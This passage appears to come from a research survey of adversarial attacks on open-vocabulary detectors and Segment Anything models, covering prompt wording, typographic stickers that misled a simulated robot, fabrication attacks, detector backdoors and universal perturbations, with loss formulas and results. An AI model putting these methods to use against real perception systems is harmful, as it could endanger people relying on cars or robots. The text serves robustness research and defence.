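The evidence for falling back on a broader category is mixed. In Thakur and Singhal's test, replacing class names with broader terms, such as "vehicle" for "bicycle", lowered mean AP on COCO from 75.2 to 56.4 for Grounding DINO and from 78.7 to 29.9 for OWLv2. These figures overstate the problem, because when the class under test was bicycle and the prompt was "vehicle", the test counted a box around a bus as an error. A very general query does fail, however. *UN-DETR* (2024), a paper on detecting unlisted objects, reports that Grounding DINO missed a lamp, a table and a laptop when the prompt was "unknown object". A defender who suspects a hidden truck may therefore find it by searching for "vehicle", but probably not by searching for any object.

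Miller and colleagues ran their seven detectors on 4,952 COCO images and removed from each image's label set the names of everything actually in it, so every box the detectors returned was wrong. With no score threshold, the detectors returned between 20 and 300 wrong boxes per image, and many of these boxes scored too high to be harmless. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the correct detections from a normal run, at most about one detection in five was correct. Naming more classes did not solve this, and Miller and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the list grew.

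Thakur and Singhal ran a small test of the same kind with OWL-ViT. They searched 100 COCO images for absent objects and counted a query as wrong if it returned any box scoring 0.10 or more. This happened in 649 of 17,947 queries (3.6%). At that rate, a user who lists 30 absent objects should expect about one of them to be falsely detected in each image. A threshold of 0.3 would produce fewer errors. Wording mattered here too, because for 176 of 2,799 image-class pairs, some names for the absent object produced a box and others did not.

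A longer list of labels makes it easier to cause a false detection, because each label gives the attacker another target and some will already score close to the detection threshold. But it also makes objects harder to hide, since an object that loses its correct label may still be detected under a similar one. Which effect matters more depends on how the system uses the detections. A car should brake for a truck even if its detector calls it a bus, but a warehouse robot that has to fetch a particular part gains nothing from a detection under the wrong label.

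### New words against a fixed attack

If the arguments so far are right, an attack trained on one word should keep much of its force against a synonym. Liang and colleagues tested this most directly, by rewording the prompts for their five vision-language models. For PaliGemma 2-3B, only the noun changed. The patch succeeded in 55.2% of cases with its training word, "people", in 57.0% with "pedestrians", in 43.4% with "humans" and in 39.2% with "persons". Even with "persons", the patch kept about 70% of its original success rate.

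The other four models got whole new sentences instead of new nouns. The rate for InternVL3-2B fell from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%, and for Qwen3-VL-2B from 20.1% to about 17%. Across all five models, the patch did worse than with its training request in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and new wording, and better in four. So guessing the wrong words usually makes the attack less effective, but rarely makes it fail completely.

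These models write their answers as text, so their results may not carry over to detectors that compare vectors. No published experiment seems to have varied the wording or length of the label set during an adversarial image attack on an open-vocabulary detector. A researcher could easily test this by taking the existing patches for Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, querying "pedestrian", "man" and "human", then adding 10 or 100 other names to the list and counting the misses again. The analysis of fusion suggests that a patch would lose more of its effect on Grounding DINO than on OWL-ViT when the labels change.

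An attacker who doesn't know the prompt's wording can also train on many phrasings. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a much stronger perturbation on SAM 3 with four phrases per image than with one. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also on SAM 3, trains its perturbation on whichever rewording it works worst on. A defender can likewise merge the model's outputs for several phrasings, but this badly hurt SAM 3's accuracy on clean images when Wang and colleagues tried it. Keeping the prompt secret therefore looks like a weak defence, because an object such as a truck has few ordinary names and the attacker can train on most of them.

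### Attacks through the typed prompt

An attacker who controls the text can fool a detector without altering the image. In *Adversarial Testing for Visual Grounding via Image-Aware Property Reduction*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for rewordings that should not change a model's answer but do. They tested OFA-VG, which takes an image and a description and returns one box. They first used ChatGPT to split a description such as "a white bird stands behind two brown birds" into the object and its properties. They then built shorter versions, such as "a white bird", and used a second vision model to check whether each still fit only the intended object. Finally, they varied characters, words and sentence structure without changing the meaning. The correct box is the same throughout, so a different box is an error.

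Chang and colleagues designed their method to test models, and it needs no access to the model's weights. It scored 21.4% on a measure of how much the altered phrases hurt the model, 8.2 to 15.1 points more than earlier methods that changed only the image or only the text. Retraining OFA-VG on the altered phrases raised its accuracy by 18.2% to 35.8%, which suggests that many of the failures came from gaps in its training. A user who typed such a phrase by accident would mostly harm their own results.

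Added text can mislead as well. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a test in which vision-language models received a picture, a description of an object and an extra caption that put the object in the wrong place. The description itself did not change, yet every model got worse, and one, SpaceR, lost 39% of its score. An open-vocabulary detector offers less to exploit here, because it matches words to regions and does not follow statements about where things are. A false caption would only give it more nouns to look for. (Words visible in the scene itself are a separate route, since they reach the model through the image.)

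The simplest attack on a detector's prompt is to delete "person" from the label set, but anyone who reads the labels would notice. Replacing a good label with a poor one would be harder to spot. In Thakur and Singhal's tests of Grounding DINO, the best and worst wordings for "person" differed by 38.4 points of AP, and the worst one need not look suspicious. This matters when the people who rely on a detector don't write its labels themselves, for instance when a contractor configures a camera system or another program generates the queries.

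Some deployments have no typed prompt to attack, such as YOLO-World running on stored phrase vectors, which an attacker can change only with access to the model file. But a stored vector need not correspond to any word, and no one can check it by reading it. Raj and Arora exploited this in Grounding DINO and GLIP by training extra vectors, placed alongside the class names, that carry a backdoor.

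## Can a detector be made to report objects that are not there?

Making a detector report an absent object should be easier than hiding a real one, since only one region has to pass the threshold for one phrase in the label set. The region may be empty, or it may contain a real object that the detector then reports under the wrong name. The simplest method is to put a written word in the scene, which requires no access to the model.

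### Why a written word can change a label

Many open-vocabulary systems build on CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web so that each image's vector would lie close to its caption's vector. Photographs often contain words from their captions, for example on signs or packaging, so the image encoder learned to respond to writing as well as to shapes. A typographic attack exploits this by placing a misleading word in the picture.

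Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, give the example of a dog with a yellow tag that has "mouse" written on it. CLIP classifies the dog as a mouse. To choose among class names, CLIP computes the cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1) between the image's vector *x* and each name's vector *w*, then applies a softmax:

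*p*(*i*) = exp(cos(*w*ᵢ, *x*)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(*w*ⱼ, *x*)/τ)

The constant τ is about 0.01 in the released models, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. Suppose the plain photograph has a similarity of 0.27 to "dog" and 0.20 to "mouse" (invented numbers). CLIP then gives "dog" a probability e⁷, or about 1,100, times that of "mouse". If the tag changes the similarities to 0.25 and 0.28, "mouse" becomes e³, or about 20, times as probable as "dog", although the similarity to "dog" has fallen by only 0.02.

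### Text in the boxes of RegionCLIP

Azuma and Matsui also tested RegionCLIP, an early open-vocabulary detector whose image encoder was initialized from CLIP's. They wrote text into every object's box in COCO and LVIS images. In one setting they gave the detector the true boxes, so it only had to classify what was in them. In the other, a separate network proposed the boxes, as in ordinary use.

Their remedy, Defense-Prefix, is a single learned vector placed before each class name like an extra word. They trained it on images with wrong words pasted in, using one loss term that favors the correct class despite the pasted word and another that keeps the results on clean images close to the original ones. CLIP's own weights stay the same. The COCO figures below are AP at an IoU of 0.5, and the LVIS figures are mAP.

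| Test | Clean images | Clean, with prefix | Text added | Text added, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, true boxes | 65.5 | 65.6 | 25.0 | 41.0 |
| COCO, proposed boxes | 29.6 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| LVIS, true boxes | 50.2 | 49.9 | 31.9 | 38.1 |
| LVIS, proposed boxes | 11.1 | 11.3 | 5.17 | 6.25 |

When RegionCLIP was given the true boxes, the added text lowered its COCO score by 62%. In one picture, the detector called a car a handbag. The results include no comparison with meaningless lettering, so some of the loss may have come from letters covering small objects. But the prefix changes only the text side of the model and didn't improve the score on clean COCO images, so the 16 points it recovered were probably lost because of what the words meant. With proposed boxes, the prefix recovered only 3.4 of the 18.6 points lost.

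No one seems to have repeated this test on the newer detectors, and the RegionCLIP figures may not carry over to all of them. Like RegionCLIP, OWL-ViT starts from an image encoder trained on captioned images, so it may well have the same weakness. Grounding DINO pairs a Swin image encoder with a BERT text encoder (*What "Not" to Detect*, 2025), and neither comes from CLIP. It may therefore respond less to writing in an image, though its later training on images paired with phrases could have taught it some of the same associations.

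### A sticker in a simulated home

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, tested typographic stickers on a simulated household robot. The robot runs HomeRobot software and has to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. HomeRobot normally relies on DETIC, an open-vocabulary detector, for boxes, outlines and names. Iranmanesh and Liu added a CLIP model that compares the contents of each DETIC box with the name of the wanted object. If the best box scores above 0.28, CLIP's result replaces DETIC's label.

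The attack targets this added CLIP model. Iranmanesh and Liu argue from the original robot's design that it is not vulnerable, since it uses DETIC alone. They added CLIP to represent other robots that depend on it. They report that they also fooled one of those robots, a navigation agent called EmbCLIP, but give no success rate.

In each trial, the researchers put one sticker with the wanted object's name on a surface along the robot's route, closer to the start than the object. Without an attack, HomeRobot completed only 10 of 1,199 trials and failed only at the final placing step in another 49. The researchers used just these 59, because in the others they could not tell whether the sticker had caused a failure.

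The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 trials (67.8%), including 7 of the 10 that it had previously completed. In 37 of the 40 it took the sticker, so it had detected an object, such as a cup, where there was only a label. In the other three it took a knife that stood in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the lettering fell inside the knife's bounding box.

With 59 trials, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The researchers placed the stickers at camera height and facing the robot's approach, so the rate applies to well-placed stickers. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the sticker never scored above 0.28, because of the viewing angle, an obstruction or how the box cropped it.

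Any threshold high enough to exclude a legible sticker would also exclude the real target, because both scored in the same range, 0.28 to 0.30. Other objects scored 0.17 to 0.25.

The robot also stores each label in a three-dimensional map and acts on the map, so a wrong label can persist. In several trials it passed the sticker, explored for some seconds and then came back to pick it up. Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards, which they did not test: confirming a label from several angles, distrusting boxes that contain printed text, and running the classifier again just before grasping. Rerunning the classifier would probably achieve little here, since the sticker was still in view when the robot grasped it and would get a similar score again.

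### Suppressing CLIP's response to text

CLIP's image encoder contains many attention heads, units that each draw information from selected parts of the image. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found a small group of heads that pass information about written text into the final image vector, and suppressed them without retraining the model.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, searched for these heads in more detail by training a small network to split each head's output into many separate features. They pasted text at known positions in ordinary images and measured how strongly each feature depended on those positions. They counted heads that scored well above their layer's average as text heads. In those heads, they forced the class token, the vector that summarises the whole image, to attend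 only to itself, so that nothing from the picture could reach it through those heads.

They tested five sizes of CLIP on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading notes attached. Average accuracy rose from 55.1% to 70.8%, compared with 66.1% for Dyslexify and 63.6% for Defense-Prefix. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), by the same group, replaced the trained network with randomly chosen directions and found the text heads in under a minute per model, with similar accuracy.

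Both papers' main experiments cover classification, and the training-free version also covers vision-language models that answer questions about images. Neither paper has a detection experiment. The method should suit the simulated robot, whose CLIP model classifies one cropped box at a time. It may suit OWL-ViT less well, because its patch-by-patch predictions do not rely on one summary vector. Many vision-language models lack a class token, so for them the researchers switched the text heads off entirely. This raised accuracy on attacked images by at most 1.73 percentage points.

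### Raising the scores of empty regions

An attacker with the model's weights can also make a detector report objects that are not there without writing any text. A fabrication attack uses the same projected gradient descent as a hiding attack, but with a loss that rewards high scores. In some closed-set detectors, it raises the objectness score, which estimates whether a region contains any object. In others, it raises the class scores directly. Against an open-vocabulary detector, the attacker would choose an empty region *r* and a phrase *t* and increase sim(*r*, *t*) until it reached γ.

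Nguyen and colleagues compared three versions of the TOG attack on the 5,000 COCO validation images, with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps. The table gives the percentage of mAP that each closed-set detector lost.

| Aim of the attack | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 55.59 | 60.22 |
| Make objects vanish | 30.80 | 39.20 |
| Fabricate objects | 14.77 | 27.46 |

The fabrication figure for Faster R-CNN may be a misprint. The survey gives the detector's mAP as 58.1 before the attack and 45.0 after it, a relative loss of 22.5%. Either way, fabrication lowered mAP the least.

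Mean average precision (mAP) is a poor measure of fabrication, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge for attacks that do not aim to lower it. Suppose a detector finds the only dog in a test with a score of 0.9, and an attack adds 50 false dogs that each score 0.6. The real dog still ranks first, so AP for dogs stays at 100%, although a user with a threshold of 0.3 now gets 51 dogs. Their survey recommends the false positive rate for these attacks, but that requires a count of correctly ignored objects, which is hard to define because any patch of background could qualify. Open vocabularies make the count easier, because a tester can run Thakur and Singhal's search for absent objects before and after the attack.

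Some attackers try to produce many false boxes to slow a system down. Many detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, a step that keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it too much. The Daedalus attack shrinks the boxes and spreads them out so that fewer are discarded. Grounding DINO descends from the DETR family of detectors, which do not need this step, and it returns at most 900 boxes, so false boxes should slow it less.

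Nobody appears to have published a fabrication attack designed for an open-vocabulary detector. The nearest results come from attacks with other goals. The survey's attack on GLIP aimed to swap labels, but the loss of mAP does not measure how many labels changed. Liang and colleagues designed patches to hide objects, but the detector sometimes drew a box around the patch itself. Raj and Arora planted triggers during training that make the detector miss objects or mislabel them, for instance by labeling an ambulance as an ordinary vehicle, but the triggers do not create new objects.

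### Absent objects without an attack

Open-vocabulary detectors return false boxes even on unaltered images, which makes an attacker's task easier. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) found that when the named object was missing, Grounding DINO often returned a large box covering most of the objects in the picture. Many false boxes also appeared when the object was present, and most were larger than the real target. The paper suggests filtering them out by size, which could work for accidental errors, but an attacker can choose a region of any size.

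Ordinary road markings can also make a detector report an object that isn't there. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024) tested detectors on unusual street scenes, and two of them, Grounding DINO and OmDet, mistook road paintings for obstacles, though nobody had designed the paintings to fool a model. Someone who wanted a car to brake could try a few painted designs without using any optimisation.

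Phrases that describe something missing can also cause false detections. If a user searches for "person without a helmet", a detector that matches mainly on "person" and "helmet" may box people who wear one. *Mastering Negation* (2026) tested a public reimplementation of Grounding DINO, which scored 13.4 on such descriptions and 16.4 on descriptions of things that are present. Retraining on pairs of opposite descriptions raised the 13.4 to 19.0, so part of the weakness comes from the training data.

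A higher threshold would remove some of these errors, but also some correct boxes. Miller and colleagues found that open-vocabulary detectors tend to give low scores even to correct boxes.

A second model can catch some of these errors. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) describes a robot that searches its stored images with CLIP and then checks the candidates with SAM 3. For "red, white, and blue painted chair", CLIP ranked two wrong images above the right one, and SAM 3 rejected both. Without visual checks, several methods picked a location for scissors when there were none. No attack caused these errors, and the researchers did not try to fool both models at once.

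### Inventing objects for SAM 3

SAM 3 has a built-in check against reporting absent objects, because it multiplies every candidate's score by a presence score, which estimates whether the prompted object is anywhere in the image. In a hypothetical picture without dogs, a candidate region might score 0.9 for "dog" while the presence score is 0.05. The product is 0.045, far below the threshold of 0.5. To make the model report a dog, an attacker would have to raise the presence score to at least 0.56 or raise both scores. An attacker who wants to hide a real dog only needs to lower the presence score.

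The check also rejects some things that are present. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that for concepts such as camouflaged objects and edges, one part of the model locates the concept but the presence score suppresses the detections. Because detections depend so heavily on this score, it is the obvious target for an attacker trying to make the model report absent objects.

The main attacks on SAM 3 do not try to create false masks. Wang and colleagues distinguish positive prompts, which name something in the image, from negative prompts, which name something absent. They trained their perturbation only on positive prompts, to remove or corrupt correct masks. Zhou and colleagues found that masks got worse as the model's confidence that the object existed fell, and based their attack on this. Neither result shows how often an altered image would make SAM 3 outline something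 that is not there. A natural test would be to run the same optimisation on negative prompts with the sign of the presence term reversed.

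## How is Segment Anything attacked, and must the attacker know the prompt?

The first Segment Anything Model (SAM) does not name objects, so an attacker can't make it misname one, but can make it draw a wrong outline or none. The attacker may not know where the user will click or draw a box. The first attacks, in May 2023, needed the exact click. By the end of that year, researchers had an attack that didn't depend on the prompt and still ruined most outlines, because SAM does most of its computation before it uses the prompt. SAM has remained harder to attack when the prompt is a box than when it is a click, and the measured damage varies widely between tests.

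### Erasing the mask for a known click

Zhang and colleagues published Attack-SAM about a month after SAM came out. Their attacker has SAM's weights and knows which point the user will click. To erase the object, the attacker pushes the pixel values inside SAM's mask below the threshold of zero. With *y*ᵢ for the value of pixel *i*, the attack minimises

*L* = Σᵢ (max(*y*ᵢ, −10) + 10)²

A pixel with a value of 8, which is inside the mask, adds 18² = 324 to this loss. A pixel at −3, already outside the mask, adds 49. The attack therefore pushes hardest on the pixels with the highest values. A pixel at −15 adds nothing, because the maximum replaces its value with −10. Without the maximum, it would add 25, and the attack would needlessly raise it toward −10. Aiming for −10 instead of a value just under zero leaves a safety margin.

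After a ten-step attack at 8/255, SAM's masks had a mean overlap of 0.049 with the masks it produced before the attack. The overlap fell only to 0.164 without the maximum in the loss, and to 0.481 with a single step of the fast gradient sign method.

In the same month, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, in which the attacker knew the click. They used 11,186 images from SA-1B (SAM's training dataset) and 200 street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. The attack used SAM's training loss, and they compared the resulting masks with the annotated ones. They scored only the best of the masks that SAM returned for each click, so the attack had to spoil all of them. Ten steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered the mean IoU on SA-1B from 0.955 to 0.607.

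That drop looks mild because the figure averages the object's IoU with the background's. The background fills most of the picture, and its IoU fell only from 0.999 to 0.980, while the object's fell from 0.911 to 0.235. With smaller perturbation budgets, the object's IoU was 0.660 at 1/255 and 0.419 at 2/255. On KITTI, the attack lowered the object's IoU from 0.597 to 0.191 with SAM's training loss, and to 0.106 with a squared-error loss like the one Zhang and colleagues had used.

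An attacker can also choose what SAM outlines. If the target value is positive, the mask grows, and in one example it covered the whole image. Zhang and colleagues also moved a mask to another place, flipped it, replaced it with a circle or a square, and made SAM return the outline of a cow for a photograph of a dog. These results are example pictures without success rates. Some had stray specks of mask, and when the target was another object in the same photograph, part of the original mask remained. Moving a mask was harder than copying it because the attack also had to erase the original.

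### A typed word that becomes a box

The released version of SAM doesn't accept text, but users can pair it with a detector that does. The open-source program LangSAM passes the user's word to Grounding DINO, which draws a box, and SAM then outlines what is in the box. In *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*, Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) attacked this setup on 100 photographs of single people, trying to invert the mask.

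The first method is an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method that changes each pixel value by one level per step. The largest change to any value averaged 11.6 levels, or about 12/255. With the word "person", the attack left an overlap of 1.4% with the original mask. The same altered images gave overlaps of 5.7% with "human" and 3.3% with "man". The standard deviation for "human" was 19.6 points, which suggests that the mask survived largely intact in a few images.

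The second method changes only the 2,653 most influential pixels at each step. It left 1.7% for "person" but 19.0% for each of the other two words, so concentrating the change made the attack depend more on the original prompt.

Jankowski and colleagues describe this as a test under text prompts, but Grounding DINO turns the words into a box, and SAM receives only the box. For a photograph of one person, "person", "human" and "man" probably produce nearly the same box. The researchers also kept the box fixed during the attack to target only SAM. In real use, Grounding DINO would process the altered image too, and might shift the box or fail to draw one. The experiment is best read as an attack on SAM with a known box, and it shows little about whether rewording a request protects the user.

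### When the user clicks somewhere else

An attack optimised for one click is much weaker when the user clicks elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues optimised a perturbation for one point, prompted SAM with a different point, and found that the resulting mask still had an overlap of 0.42 with the original. They suggest that because SAM outlines what lies around the click, the perturbation concentrates on that area and has less effect elsewhere. Optimising against 100 points at once cut the overlap to 0.125, and 400 points cut it to 0.097. The attacker no longer needed to know the click's position, though these tests still assumed that the user would click and not draw a box. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023) criticises the basic version of Attack-SAM for assuming that the attacker knows the prompt's type and position. It tries to attack SAM without knowing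 the prompt or the weights, which depends on the perturbation transferring between models.

An attacker often knows which object to hide but not where on it the user will click. Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, built an attack for this case. The attacker draws a rectangle *R* around the object, lays a grid of *m* × *n* points over it, and minimises the average of the Attack-SAM loss over those points:

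*L*(*R*) = (1/*mn*) Σₚ *L*(*x* + δ, *p*)

They tested this on 200 SA-1B images, with rectangles a third of the image's width and height. The user's click was a random point in the rectangle, so it seldom fell on one of the grid points. For comparison, they ran Attack-SAM against only the centre of the rectangle. The table gives the percentage overlap between SAM's masks before and after each attack.

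| Budget | Attack on the centre point | Attack on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 8/255 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 16/255 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The grid helps most when the perturbation budget is small. At 8/255, attacking the centre alone already spoils nearly every mask in the rectangle, whereas Zhang and colleagues still had 42% left when the second click could be anywhere in the image. The two tests used different images, but their results fit the idea that a single-point attack weakens with distance from its point. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a corgi loses its mask while everything outside the rectangle keeps its own, which would make the attack harder to notice. Shen and colleagues tested only click prompts.

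### Attacking the encoding

An attacker can also leave the prompt out of the calculation. If φ is SAM's image encoder, *h* its prompt encoder and *g* its mask decoder, the mask for an image *x* and a prompt *p* is

mask = *g*(φ(*x*), *h*(*p*))

The prompt appears only in *h*(*p*), and SAM reuses the encoding φ(*x*) for every prompt. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, proposed in November 2023 to push this encoding as far as possible from its clean value:

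maximise ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ(*x*)‖² over δ, within the budget ε

The formula contains no prompt, mask or label, so one run of the attack covers every prompt, whereas an attack on a particular mask has to be rerun for each new mask. The attack needs a random starting point because at δ = 0 the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero.

A large change in the encoding may not change the mask much, since the decoder might not use the part that changed. Croce and Hein tested this on 589 objects in 100 images from ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes with hand-drawn masks. They clicked once on each object, at the point farthest from its edge, and compared SAM's mask with the hand-drawn one.

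They also trained a universal version, in which a single δ maximises the sum of these distances over 100 other ADE20K images. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

| Budget | One perturbation per image | One perturbation for all images |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| 1/255 | 16.7 | 59.0 |
| 2/255 | 11.6 | 45.1 |
| 4/255 | 9.4 | 20.1 |
| 8/255 | 7.3 | 11.2 |

An image-specific attack removed almost three quarters of the mask overlap by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, without any knowledge of the click. A universal perturbation had almost no effect at that limit but came close to the image-specific attack at 8/255.

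Prompting again did not help the user much. Croce and Hein tried up to four clicks on the object and four outside it, and in most of their examples SAM still failed to recover the object, especially at 8/255. With a box, SAM often returned an almost empty mask, or one covering the part of the box around the object. The attack could not fully erase the mask when the box contained the whole image. The results for extra clicks and boxes are also shown only as example images, without averages.

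The same approach worked on SEEM, a promptable segmentation model that also accepts object names as text. With a perturbation of 1/255, one altered image gave poor masks for all the names shown. SEEM's image encoder does not receive the text, so the model uses the same damaged encoding whichever name is given, much as a late-fusion detector such as OWL-ViT would.

A user can get a new encoding by changing the image. SAM has an optional mode that cuts the image into crops, encodes each separately and combines the masks. In this mode, SAM recovered several objects that the attack had erased, especially small ones, probably because each crop contains only part of the perturbation. Croce and Hein then optimised the perturbation on a random crop in 80% of the steps, with each crop covering 30% to 90% of the image's width and height. The new perturbation did more damage in crop mode and slightly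 less in the ordinary mode. Cropping therefore helps more than clicking again, but only if the attacker hasn't optimised for it.

### One perturbation for many images and prompts

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, report that the usual way of attacking SAM, which starts from the image, works for single images but fails when one perturbation must work for all images. Their method starts from the perturbation instead, training it so that the encoder's output for it is similar to the outputs for altered copies of it and different from the outputs for ordinary images. The aim is presumably a pattern that the encoder responds to regardless of the underlying image. Croce and Hein's table shows that a simple sum over images can also work if the attack targets the encoding and the budget is large enough.

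Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, went back to attacking the mask, but with random prompts. The method has three parts:

1. For each training image, choose ten random prompts and merge the resulting masks into one outline of the main content.
2. Push the pixel values inside this outline below zero and those outside it above zero, so that object and background change places.
3. Split the image into coarse shapes and fine texture, then change the texture as much as possible while keeping the shapes close to the original. The researchers chose this because earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

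They made each perturbation from 100 images, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on 2,000 others from the same dataset. The table gives mIoU in per cent for the version of SAM with the smallest encoder. They trained perturbations "from clicks" with random clicks as prompts, and likewise for boxes. The figures for mixed prompts are the clean scores minus the reported drops.

| Test images | Clicks: no attack | Clicks: perturbation from clicks | Clicks: perturbation from boxes | Boxes: no attack | Boxes: perturbation from boxes | Boxes: perturbation from clicks |
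|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 74.6 | 4.9 | 27.6 |
| COCO | 62.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 79.0 | 3.0 | 53.7 |
| Cityscapes | 50.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 64.6 | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| SA-1B | 77.2 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 89.4 | 5.2 | 27.4 |

DarkSAM's single fixed pattern removed almost all of the masks on unseen images when the type of prompt was the same as the one used to create the pattern. Zhou and colleagues also adapted Attack-SAM into a universal attack, which applies one pattern to every image. With point prompts on COCO, it lowered the segmentation score by only 1.4 points, compared with 61.6 for DarkSAM.

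DarkSAM describes its attack as prompt-free, and the attacker indeed doesn't need to know the user's prompt, but training the perturbation uses prompts. On COCO, a perturbation trained with clicks left more than half of the mask overlap intact when the user drew a box, while one trained with boxes worked as well against clicks as one trained with clicks. These results favor training with boxes when the attacker doesn't know which type of prompt the user will choose.

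The training images usually mattered less. A perturbation trained on Cityscapes, which contains only street scenes, left 22.2% for click prompts and 26.4% for box prompts on COCO's more varied photographs.

### Steering towards a warped copy

In *Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation*, Lu, Yang and Wang (2024) wanted to protect pictures from people who would cut objects out of them without permission. The protective noise has to work on unknown models and prompts. They found that noise made for one prompt looked quite different from noise made for another. Noise made for a click or a box hardly affected masks from a text prompt, and noise made for a text prompt hardly affected masks from a box.

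Like Croce and Hein, they attacked the encoding. But they argue that pushing it away from its clean value may move it in a direction that means little to another model, and that pushing it towards the encoding of a believable image is better. Their method first builds that image by warping the original, adjusting how far and in which direction each pixel moves until the copy has a very different structure. Further terms keep neighbouring pixels moving together and use a short trial attack to keep the copy's encoding reachable within the perturbation budget. The second stage moves the original picture's encoding towards that of the warped copy in 40 steps, with a budget of 8/255. SAM's masks then tend to follow the warped shapes.

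They tested this on 1,000 SA-1B images with 98,875 annotated masks, using five random clicks and boxes of three sizes for each mask. An attacker with the weights got these results:

| Attack at 8/255 | Remaining mIoU (%) | Masks with IoU below 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM on many clicks | 68.1 | 6.9 |
| Push the encoding away from the original | 63.5 | 13.1 |
| Push it towards another photograph | 61.1 | 13.1 |
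| Push it towards the warped copy | 51.5 | 20.8 |

Steering towards the warped copy worked best, but more than half of the overlap remained. In DarkSAM's tests on SA-1B, the unattacked model of the same size scored 77.2% with clicks and 89.4% with boxes, so this attack removed somewhat more than a third of the overlap.

At the same budget, the many-click version of Attack-SAM left about 10% in the test by Zhang and colleagues and 68% in the test by Lu and colleagues. The second test also used boxes, attempted nearly 100 masks per image, many of them presumably small, and compared the results with annotations instead of SAM's own clean masks. Lu and colleagues don't report clicks and boxes separately, so it isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed.

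SA-1B images and box prompts can't fully explain the high scores in the table, because DarkSAM cut the score to 5.2% with box prompts on SA-1B. Its budget was slightly larger, at 10/255, but it had the harder task of using one pattern for every image. The high scores are therefore probably due more to weak attacks than to SAM's robustness. Still, the weaker attack results are a reason for caution for an owner who wants to protect a picture, since a thief can try many prompts and needs only one good mask.

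### Clicks and boxes together

A user who fails with a click may still succeed with a box, and averaging over prompts can hide this. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attack as successful only if the click mask and the box mask both had an IoU below 0.5 with their clean versions.

Their cross-prompt attack concentrates on the parts of the encoding that matter to both types of prompt. The encoding consists of many channels, each a map of some feature across the picture. The researchers set each channel to zero in turn and measured how much the output changed, once for a click and once for a box. They took the five most influential channels for each type and kept those that appeared in both lists. The attack then pushes each shared channel *f*ᵢ towards the negative of its clean value:

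minimise Σᵢ ‖*f*ᵢ(*x* + δ) + *f*ᵢ(*x*)‖² over δ

They compared this with attacks on a click alone and on a box alone, each with 20 steps. The figures are percentage success rates on the first SAM.

| Budget | COCO: click attack | COCO: box attack | COCO: shared channels | SA-1B: click attack | SA-1B: box attack | SA-1B: shared channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 20.4 |
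| 8/255 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| 16/255 | 11.4 | 35.7 | 60.2 | 3.3 | 44.5 | 75.6 |

The click attack almost never defeated both click and box prompts. At 8/255, the box attack did nearly as well as the shared-channel attack, which agrees with DarkSAM's finding that perturbations made for boxes also work on clicks. The shared-channel attack was clearly better only at 16/255, twice the usual budget, where the noise is easier to see. SAM 2 was more robust, with attack success rates of 33% to 37% at 16/255 across three datasets. The paper also presents a defence that retrains 512 of SAM's parameters.

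At 4/255, the smallest budget tested, the shared-channel attack succeeded on a fifth of the SA-1B images but only 5.7% of the COCO images. Croce and Hein needed only 1/255 to defeat a click prompt with a perturbation computed for a single image. A universal perturbation, or one that must defeat both types of prompt, needs a considerably larger budget.

Boxes are harder to defeat than clicks partly because they give SAM more information. A box marks the object's limits on all four sides, while with a click the decoder has to infer from the encoding how far the object extends. Scoring also favors boxes. If an object takes up 60% of its box and the attacked model simply fills the box, the IoU is still 0.6, enough to count as a surviving mask under the rule that Long and colleagues use. A click gives the model no such region to fill. In SAM 3, Zhou and colleagues still found boxes harder to attack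 than clicks or words, and gave them extra weight when training their perturbation.

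## Did text prompts make SAM 3 easier to attack?

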